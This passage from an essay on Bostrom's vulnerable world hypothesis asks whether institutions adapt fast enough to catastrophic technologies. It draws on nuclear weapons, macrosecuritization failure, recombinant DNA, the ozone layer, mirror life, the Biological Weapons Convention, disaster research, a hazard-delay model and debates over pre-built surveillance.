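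Survivors' records also make adaptation look more successful than it is. If a nuclear war had destroyed everything, including universities and archives, nobody would now count it as a failure of governance. Any historians alive today would therefore find no such war in the record, whether the risk had been 5 per cent or 50. This distortion is only partial in the nuclear case. Scouras (2019) argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war threatens catastrophe but not human extinction, so many people would probably have survived to write about it. The absence of nuclear war is therefore some evidence that the risk was low, but not much. Even ignoring survivorship, someone who initially thought 5 and 50 per cent equally likely should now be only about 66 per cent confident in the lower figure. The absence of a catastrophe could be far weaker evidence of low risk if that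 catastrophe would have left nobody to study it.

### Why great powers put the nation first

Deudney and Wendt expected the vulnerability of states to push them toward a common authority. Sears, who also thought that nuclear weapons had made national defense obsolete, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states so rarely act accordingly. Scholars of international relations say that leaders "securitize" an issue when they persuade an audience that it threatens survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. "Macrosecuritization" is the same process on a scale larger than the state, and Sears studied cases where the threat is to humanity. He called the usual outcome "macrosecuritization failure".

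Sears studied three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and artificial intelligence since 2014. His main finding, according to the dissertation abstract reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, is that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree or compete, because no world body has the authority to act on humanity's behalf. Leaders can describe a dangerous technology as a threat to everyone or as a threat from a rival, and when they do the latter, they pursue national power even at humanity's expense.

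Sears names three conditions that influence which description prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic groups have over their governments' audiences, and what political leaders believe. The Baruch Plan failed on all three. Both sides knew the American monopoly was temporary. The scientists who wanted international control had less influence than the soldiers and politicians who saw the bomb as a national asset. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for such a drastic change, and Stalin was intent on having his own bomb.

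The finding weakens the optimist's suggestion that a greater danger would have made states more willing to cooperate. A more powerful bomb gives them more reason to fear for humanity, but also more reason to fear an enemy that has it. If both fears grow together, more danger may not bring the great powers any closer to agreement.

Three cases is a small sample, and scholars can dispute how to classify them. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, lists the issues on which, according to Sears's dissertation, great powers agreed that humanity was at risk. They include nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. The failures include international control of atomic energy, a general ban on nuclear weapons, and climate change. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes, because the Soviet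 Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. He also suggests that limits on missile defenses were an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. These changes would alter the tally without refuting Sears, since the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses when tension between them had eased, as his theory would predict.

Elsewhere Sears considered an even bleaker possibility, which he called the "anarchy-technology dilemma". Perhaps every intelligent species learns how to destroy itself before it develops the political structures to prevent that. If so, institutions always adapt too late. This would explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, but so would many other things, such as life being extremely rare. The lack of such signs is therefore very weak evidence for the idea.

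### Adapting to the bomb by depending on it

Institutions can adapt to make use of a danger as well as to control it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, builds on Sears's work to explain how states first adopted the bomb and then became unable to give it up.

The Collingridge dilemma is part of the explanation. When a technology is new, people do not yet agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they do, they have organized so much around it that it is hard to remove. In 1946 there were few bombs to dismantle, but leaders disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity at all. By the time of the Cuban crisis they could hardly doubt the danger, but armies, alliances and careers depended on nuclear weapons. Rabitz identifies the same problem in a general theory of how states regulate technology.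 Cooperation is hardest when a technology is new and becomes easier with time, but lock-in meanwhile reduces the capacity to change course.

The article also argues that each government bears only a small part of the risk. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but would lead to a far worse war if deterrence ever failed. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.5 per cent a year. A president who serves four years faces a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and enjoys whatever peace the weapons bring. Over a century the chance is 39 per cent, and over five centuries it is 92 per cent. Each government can therefore decide that the weapons are worth the risk during its own term and pass them on, although disaster is almost certain eventually if every government does the same.

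Voters give politicians little reason to behave differently. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. They tend to think that it is in the distant future or that they can do nothing about it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also explain this by people's sense of time, because calling something an existential threat means saying that humanity's time may run out.

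Lewis-Jones adds a psychological form of dependence. He uses the term "nuclearism" for the habit of treating nuclear weapons as a solution to all kinds of problems, including the insecurity the weapons create. On his account, having the bomb has become part of nuclear states' identity, so disarmament threatens that identity even where it would make them safer. This is hard to test because governments behave much the same whether they keep their weapons out of habit or fear.

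Some countries without nuclear weapons also depend on them. Germany, Japan and South Korea have relied on the United States to deter attacks, which is one reason they have not built nuclear weapons of their own. The American arsenal has therefore helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine. If the United States disarmed without settling the conflicts that frighten its allies, several of them might build their own weapons.

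Reliance on nuclear weapons complicates the adaptation objection more than slow adaptation does. Extra time helps institutions that are moving slowly toward control, but those that adapt to a weapon by relying on it can make control harder with each passing year. In the notation used earlier, g may rise as governments learn to manage the bomb, while their reliance on it keeps d high.

The large cuts after 1986 show that lock-in is not absolute. But they left Washington and Moscow with enough warheads to deter each other, so neither had to stop depending on the bomb. South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and it did so after Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola and the Soviet threat had receded.

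## Does control come before harm or only after it?

Bostrom warns policymakers against assuming that the world can manage any drawback of a technology after inventing it. Most controls on explosives, aircraft and nuclear weapons came only after an attack or a scare. That would be too late for a danger that civilization could not survive even once. The adaptation objection therefore needs cases where people acted before the harm. The best candidates are the 1970s rules on gene splicing, the treaty on the ozone layer and current efforts to prevent "mirror life".

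### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

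By 1973 the technique had become easy enough to worry many more biologists. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines for its grantees in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

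The scientists lost little by waiting, and almost no biotechnology industry existed to object. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was two months old when the guidelines appeared. Companies later followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to make them binding on everyone but passed none.

The feared epidemic never happened, and NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979 as evidence grew that the risk was smaller than people had thought. Scientists had shown that they could pause research over a risk that was only suspected, but nobody can say whether the pause prevented any harm. The organizers of Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was secretly setting up a program to use the same techniques in weapons.

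### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, were a threat to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Two reactions then follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

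The first destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃). The second frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

At that point the case against CFCs rested on a theory and some laboratory chemistry. CFCs in spray cans had cheap alternatives, such as pumps and other propellants, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and industrial cleaning, and world production was growing again by the mid-1980s. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs.

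Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than 30 per cent. No model had predicted this ozone hole. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could supply substitutes for most uses in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. Scientists did not announce the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to chlorine until after the signing. In 1990 governments agreed to end production altogether and to help poorer countries pay for the change.

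Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, after damage to the ozone layer was visible, but before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole and before most substitutes were on sale. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole did not drive the talks, because nobody yet knew its cause. It probably still had some effect on the governments that had to approve the treaty. They nonetheless acted before most of the harm occurred. In 2009, Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty and found that two thirds of the global ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

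Ozone is the clearest case in which international control averted an enormous harm. Governments could wait thirteen years after the first warning because the damage built up slowly and was largely reversible.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things use only one form of each, such as "right-handed" DNA and "left-handed" amino acids in proteins. In principle, biologists could build a bacterium entirely from the reversed forms. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that human antibodies would not work against such a bacterium, antibiotics might fail, and the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not recognize it. It could spread through people, livestock, crops and wild species with little to stop it.

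Nobody has made a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might make one in ten to thirty years.

The warning about mirror life came before most of the response to it. A 1992 letter to *Science*, quoted by Smith (2025) in *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, pointed out that mirror life "would have built-in immunity" to attack by normal life. The European Union, the United States and China nevertheless funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, Ireland reports. Most scientists who had considered the question assumed that mirror organisms would interact too little with ordinary life to harm it, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay from December 2024.

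That month 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward mirror life, published a detailed warning in *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even under the tightest containment, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

Several American funders have since agreed, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded that creating mirror life could pose a "catastrophic threat to humanity". GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that an American and a Chinese nongovernmental organization jointly declared that such organisms should never exist. An international group whose chairs include a Chinese and a European research leader is drafting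 policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

The firmest government action is a footnote in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. The policy bars federal funding for several kinds of dangerous research, and its third footnote adds the "creation of mirror organisms". Researchers who fail to recognize and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to another footnote, stopping such research at every American organization would take new legislation. The policy also leaves purely computational design of organisms mostly unrestricted.

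When the new US policy on risky pathogen research appeared, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, and some scientists thought a ban premature, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

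Mirror life is still the best example of action ahead of harm. Funders and a major government moved within twenty months of the 2024 warning, although no accident had prompted them and the organism did not exist. But research institutions had known the basic idea since the 1992 letter and did little with it for 32 years, until a group of prominent scientists worked out the details and organized a campaign.

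Restraint has also required little sacrifice so far. No company sells mirror bacteria, and no army is known to want them. Mirror-image molecules are more valuable because some could make drugs that last longer in the body, so biologists disagree about how close their work should come to creating a mirror cell. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers a few narrow red lines to a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). NTI's *Risky Business* proposes screening customers who buy critical materials, such as synthetic enzymes.

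These measures should work best while making a mirror cell would require rare skills and large grants. The UN board expects continued progress to lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop that discussed how governance might "evolve in tandem with the science". This is close to the co-evolution that Bostrom's critics imagine, but if the 38 scientists are right, the rules must be in place before anyone can complete the last step.

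### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969. His advisers doubted that germ weapons were very useful on a battlefield, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it was giving up little.

Soviet leaders judged the value differently. They signed the convention, then began greatly expanding their program in 1973 and 1974, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the program's real scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected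 in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Inspection would be difficult because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and a dangerous stock of germs takes up little space. Governments negotiated an inspection system for six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defense secrets.

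The Biological Weapons Convention came early in one respect, since governments outlawed these weapons before genetic engineering could improve them. But the Soviet program grew after the ban. Counting treaties signed before a disaster would therefore exaggerate how often control came first.

### What disasters change

COVID-19 suggests that harm does not reliably lead to control. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, about one-eightieth of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

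WHO member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, more than five years after the Covid-19 emergency began. Governments cannot yet sign it because they have not finished an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and, in return, get fair access to the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Many poorer countries waited a long time for vaccines during the pandemic and want firm guarantees of that access.

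The annex was due in May 2026, but governments gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data should be kept and when a company's duty to share benefits should begin. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that talks in September ended without consensus and that some delegates saw no reason to hurry. After another round in November, governments still aimed to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be more than seven years after the emergency began.

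Even if completed, the WHO pandemic agreement would leave the semi-anarchic default condition in place, because its text denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or other national measures.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is the standard work on "focusing events", meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Birkland studied news coverage and congressional testimony after American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters usually drew attention, but what happened next depended on who was ready to use it. Scientists and engineers had long pressed for earthquake safety, so hearings after earthquakes dealt with prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and hearings after them dealt more with relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended years of deadlock in Congress and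 led to a major law within 17 months, partly because drafts already existed.

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland found that governments sometimes learn from disasters, but that many recommendations go unused. After bombers destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, for example, an American commission proposed security reforms that the government had only partly carried out by September 2001.

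Case studies of famous disasters may exaggerate how much disasters change policy, because researchers tend to choose events that people remember. Nohrstedt and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2021 study in *Nature Communications*, which compared natural disasters with changes in disaster policy in 85 countries over eight years. Countries that suffered more frequent or more severe disasters generally did not improve their policies more than others. The study relied partly on governments' own reports of progress, which may be unreliable, but its findings are still serious evidence against the view that harm automatically leads to control.

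Attention can also depend on luck. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States and found that the American government was less likely to send relief when other big stories, such as the Olympic Games, filled the news. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

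Public attention to a risk fades after a disaster. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in flooded American communities rose by about 9 per cent after a flood and returned to its earlier level within nine years. This is evidence about households rather than governments, but politicians answer to households. Healy and Malhotra (2009) estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage, yet they found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparedness. An elected government therefore has a reason to wait for a disaster even when acting first would be much cheaper.

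Climate change seldom produces a focusing event of this kind, because each storm or heat wave has several causes and the warming is gradual. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, a range that later research has narrowed. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century.

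That estimate is lower than those of a decade earlier, partly because governments subsidized solar panels until they became cheap. Adaptation is happening, but over half a century and mostly by making alternatives to fossil fuels attractive. A world with Bostrom's "worse global warming" might not have had time to adapt this way.

### What the successes had in common

The cases differ in several ways that could explain why some controls came early and worked.

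| Case | Who had to change | Cost of restraint | Military value | Evidence when control began | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories, mostly on public grants | Low | Left off the agenda | Weak | Fair, through funders |
| Ozone layer | A small number of chemical companies | Low | Little | Good theory and visible damage | Good |
| Mirror life | A few laboratories | Low so far | None obvious | Strong reasoning, no direct test | Fair while few can try |
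| Biological weapons | Every state | Low for Washington, high for Moscow | Disputed | Clear | Very poor |
| Climate change | Nearly everyone | High | Armies run on fuel | Strong | Fairly good |
| Pandemics | Every state | Moderate | Little | Overwhelming | Fair |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially since favorable conditions tend to occur together. But clear evidence was plainly not enough on its own, since decades of strong evidence have only slowed the growth of carbon emissions. Biologists, by contrast, paused their experiments on a suspicion.

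Differences in costs and benefits help explain why the United States led the Montreal Protocol but abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates for the country. Complying with Montreal would cost it about $21 billion and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, while Kyoto would cost $325 billion and bring only $12 billion in benefits. The climate figures depend heavily on how economists value harm to future generations and other countries.

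Checking compliance matters most when someone has a strong motive to cheat. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect this violation by measuring the air, but Soviet germ factories left no such trace. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that a method for detecting mirror life may be on the way. Even so, finding an organism after its release would be a poor substitute for finding the laboratory beforehand.

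A black ball would probably lack several of these advantages, depending on its type. A Type-1 danger is by definition easy to use, so very many people would have to be stopped, and their preparations would be hard to detect. If it relied on common materials, as easy nukes do, restraint would also be very expensive. The best hope is that the technology is difficult at first. Mirror life is still difficult enough that a few funders can hold it back, but easy nukes would have been easy from the start.

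If a weapon made a first strike safe, only a few governments would be involved, and they might fully understand the danger. But each would find the weapon valuable, fear that its rival was cheating and have trouble checking. In those respects the weapon would resemble the Soviet germ program more than CFCs. Nuclear treaties have worked only where states could count each other's weapons.

Type-2b dangers vary more. CFCs and carbon dioxide both do damage because millions of people each contribute a little, but CFCs had affordable substitutes within a few years. A black ball of this type could be as easy to control as CFCs if it had a cheap replacement. In Bostrom's example of worse global warming, people would have to give up most of the energy they use before a replacement was available.

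The condition missing in a Type-0 accident is evidence of the danger, which the biologists of 1974 at least suspected. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen argued that ozone loss could easily have been much worse. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. If industry had built its gases around bromine, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

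## Can control wait until the danger is visible?

Someone could accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still want to postpone strong surveillance and global governance until a particular black ball is identified. The world would then avoid creating powers it might never need. Bostrom compares this plan to letting the world sleep and trusting it to leap out of bed when the alarm goes off. He doubts it would work, because effective control takes years to build and the danger might leave only days to respond.

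### Why control takes years

Bostrom points out that international agreement takes several slow steps. Supporters must explain why an arrangement is necessary and answer objections. Governments must then negotiate a version they can all accept, work out the details and set up institutions to run it. Holdouts and domestic opponents can delay progress for decades, even when nobody disputes that the stakes are large. A country that had agreed may also change its mind before a reluctant one is ready to join.

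The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not taken effect because all 44 countries named in it must ratify it first. The United States and China signed but never ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, so an agreement can influence governments before it becomes binding. Voluntary restraint would be much less reassuring if one violator could cause a global catastrophe.

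Reaching agreement gets harder as the number of countries grows. Suppose a plan needs all 193 members of the United Nations to agree in the same year, and each is willing in 99 years out of 100, independently of the others. All of them would be willing in only 14 per cent of years, and the average wait would be seven years. Real governments influence one another, and a shared fright could persuade many of them at once. One dominant country could also impose a solution faster, but Bostrom notes that such a country would already provide a weak form of global governance.

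A government does not need other countries' consent to monitor its own citizens. But Bostrom thinks the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. Some of the delay would come from manufacturing. Phone makers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and at that rate equipping eight billion people would take almost seven years. A crash program could save time by using the phones people already carry.

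Making the system reliable is harder to do quickly. The software would have to find perhaps 8,000 potential attackers among eight billion people. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million, or a thousand for every attacker. That is ten times the ratio that Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept. If a single attack could kill billions, the system would also have to miss almost nobody. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 8,000 separate attempts, it could fail on only about one in 76,000. Engineers usually reach such low failure rates by operating a system for years and correcting its mistakes.

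### How much warning would there be?

To show how short the lead time could be, Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments would have days or perhaps hours to respond. Lead time could even be negative, meaning that control would have to be working before everyone could see the danger. This could happen if many people denied the danger, or if governments could not explain it without telling potential attackers what to do.

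Nielsen recounts a real case of the second problem. The American nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that he knew such a simple way to make a crude bomb that he did not want to describe it. After reading the interview, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design himself. But a bomb still needs nuclear material that is very hard to get.

Bostrom's scenario is possible, but he does not estimate how likely it is. Dangerous knowledge has usually taken much longer to turn into a weapon. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first bomb test came six and a half years later, after an enormous effort. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. These cases suggest a lead time of days would be rare. They are a weaker guide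 to Type-1 black balls, which by definition are easy to use.

Bostrom concedes that spectacular "warning shots" would probably create support for drastic action. This helps the adaptation objection, but only if the early attacks leave most of civilization intact. They would in the easy nukes scenario, because each bomb destroys one city. With a pathogen that could kill billions from one release, the only warnings might be failed attempts or milder outbreaks.

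Even repeated warnings might not give governments enough time to respond. Suppose that 8,000 people each destroy a city, that their attacks are spread evenly over ten years, and that each attack kills a million people. Deaths would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, about 1.2 billion, after 18 months. Frightened governments would want to act, but making a monitoring device for everyone at the present rate of phone production would take more than four times that long. If the attacks were spread over a century instead, governments would have 15 years, and a crash program might succeed.

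### Hazard and delay

A simple formula shows how fast institutions would have to respond. Let h be the hazard, the yearly rate at which devastation would strike a world without effective control, and let L be the response time in years. If the hazard is constant until control begins and zero afterwards, the chance of surviving the delay is

exp(−hL),

where exp is the exponential function. A hazard of 0.01 means a chance of about 1 per cent in a year, and a hazard of 0.5 means about 39 per cent. The hazards below are illustrations, not estimates. The 24-year delay is roughly the time between the construction of a synthetic poliovirus in 2002 and the American policy on DNA orders in November 2026.

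| Hazard per year | Chance of surviving a 24-year delay | Longest delay that keeps total risk to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79% | 10.5 years |
| 0.05 | 30% | 2.1 years |
| 0.1 | 9% | About 1 year |
| 0.5 | Less than 0.001% | 11 weeks |

The total risk depends only on h multiplied by L. If the hazard doubles, institutions have to respond in half the time to keep the risk the same. Critics may be right that institutions respond faster to greater dangers, but they have to show that response time falls at least in proportion to the rise in the hazard. Suppose the hazard rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, and governments cut their response time from 10.5 years to 2.1. They respond five times faster, but the total risk still rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

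Lead time reduces the exposure. If governments need 24 years to respond but see the danger 20 years before anyone can cause it, the world is exposed for only four years. Its chance of surviving those years would be 96 per cent at a hazard of 0.01, but only 14 per cent at a hazard of 0.5. A negative lead time, in which governments see the danger only after someone can cause it, adds to the exposure.

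The hazard might also grow while governments are preparing, for example because a technique becomes cheaper. If it starts at 0.01 a year and doubles every five years, the chance of surviving a 24-year delay is 14 per cent, compared with 79 per cent if the hazard stays constant. On the other hand, the formula leaves out partial controls, which can raise the chance of survival by lowering the hazard before full control is ready.

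### Does control get harder with time?

Waiting could lengthen the response time. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people learn a technology's harms only once control "has become costly and slow". This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, helped make nuclear weapons so hard to give up. If Collingridge is right, people may become more willing to act as a danger becomes more visible, while acting becomes harder as the technology becomes more important.

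He based the dilemma mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares it with later decades and finds that control often lags and then catches up. The United States put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. Tighter rules on coal-fired power stations helped cut the estimated yearly deaths from their pollution from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. But the article counts this pattern as a success only where nature is "sufficiently forgiving", without sudden collapses or irreversible damage, and black balls do not meet that condition.

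Control has worked best where regulators already understood how the harm occurred, as with familiar pollutants. Accidents at nuclear power stations and on airliners are hard to predict, but control has worked there too because a limited number of expert organizations could build in several layers of protection. Research is also fairly easy to control, since funders can halt a risky experiment. But the article warns that when such an experiment ends safely, nobody can be sure whether the precautions were good or the researchers were lucky.

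Control is harder when scientists discover a new way that something causes harm, when a technology's name covers many different techniques, or when the harm depends on what users choose to do. A Type-1 vulnerability clearly depends on users' choices, so regulators would have to control many people's behavior as well as the technology. That behavior is difficult to monitor, and controlling it threatens people's liberties. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares this problem to attempts to limit the dangers of guns.

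Critics dispute the neat division between an early period of ignorance and a late period of powerlessness. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge himself criticized it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report the objection that he separated technology too sharply from society. They also stress his remedies, which were to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes people could find quickly and correct cheaply. This is good advice for gray balls, but it would not help after a mistake that destroyed civilization. It is still a reason not to develop technologies that make such a mistake possible.

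#### The pacing problem

The legal scholar Gary Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. In a 2011 book he argued that many laws assume a fairly static world, and that legislatures, regulators and courts have also become slower to adapt. For example, a 1986 American statute, written before most people had email, let the police read without a warrant any email stored for more than 180 days. Congress passed its main law on toxic chemicals in 1976 and did not thoroughly revise it until 2016.

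Examples like these show that some laws lag badly, but critics can find others that adapted. In 2010, without waiting for Congress, a federal appeals court held that the police did need a warrant for stored email. That year Jason and Susan Yackee published a study of a large set of federal regulations and found that procedural requirements did not generally prevent agencies from issuing rules quickly and in large numbers. Courts can also apply older legal principles to new inventions, as they did when they applied the law of negligence to cars.

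For the vulnerable world hypothesis, the important comparison is between the lead time for a particular danger and the time needed to control it. A popular version of the pacing problem instead compares exponential change in technology with incremental change in legal systems. This is imprecise because law and technology have no common unit of speed. A tenfold rise in computing power may require no new rule, while one small discovery about a pathogen might require several at once.

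According to the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, the policy writer Adam Thierer considers the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more emphasis on its social causes. The two overlap, but they have different implications for waiting. Governments can solve the problem by hiring more staff or simplifying procedures if the only trouble is that lawmakers are slow, but a faster legislature will still face determined opposition if people have also come to depend on the technology.

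#### The ingenuity gap

In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that societies need more ingenuity to solve their problems as the world becomes more complex and changes faster, and that some cannot produce enough. By "ingenuity" he meant practical ideas for arranging both technology and institutions. The shortage is often of social ingenuity, such as the ability to design a fair water market or a working court. Without it, engineers' inventions may never reach the people who need them.

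His evidence came largely from poor countries short of farmland, forests or fresh water. Scarcity there increased the need for reform, but it also led powerful groups to fight over what remained and to block reforms that threatened them. This challenges the view that greater danger produces a stronger response, because the danger can also damage the institutions that have to respond.

Economists such as Julian Simon were more optimistic. Simon expected scarcity to raise prices, which would encourage people to find substitutes. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next decade, and he won. But Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. Finding a substitute for copper is also easier than persuading rival states to accept inspections, and markets reward it more reliably.

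Homer-Dixon's idea is hard to test because nobody can measure a society's need for ingenuity independently of its success. If a reform fails, he can say the society lacked ingenuity, but its leaders may have known what to do and chosen not to do it. His case studies are better evidence that scarcity can weaken institutions than that a general gap between the need for ingenuity and its supply is widening.

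### Surveillance built in advance

If governments might have only days to respond, they would have to build the necessary system beforehand. Bostrom suggests developing the capacity for intrusive surveillance and rapid interception without using much of it at first. In his terms, the world would then no longer meet one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, because states could prevent almost any attack if they had to.

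Bostrom admits that a system kept on standby would do some of the same harm as one in use, since it could make oppression more likely. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a critic of government surveillance, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would still be there if worse people came to power or a panic made voters forget the rule. Bostrom also notes that a well-designed system might have unnoticed flaws, or that other governments might copy it without the safeguards.

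He replies partly that if governments wait, they may build a surveillance system in the middle of a crisis, when people are frightened and few will insist on safeguards. A careful project begun in calmer times could prevent that and so might lower the risk of totalitarianism. The USA PATRIOT Act gives this argument some support, since it greatly expanded surveillance powers and became law only 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But starting early would not necessarily prevent the problem, because a frightened government could take over the existing system and remove its safeguards.

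Bostrom thinks the hypothesis supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. But cameras used to catch someone preparing a bomb could also be used to catch someone planning a protest. He therefore suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and officials see only the information they need.

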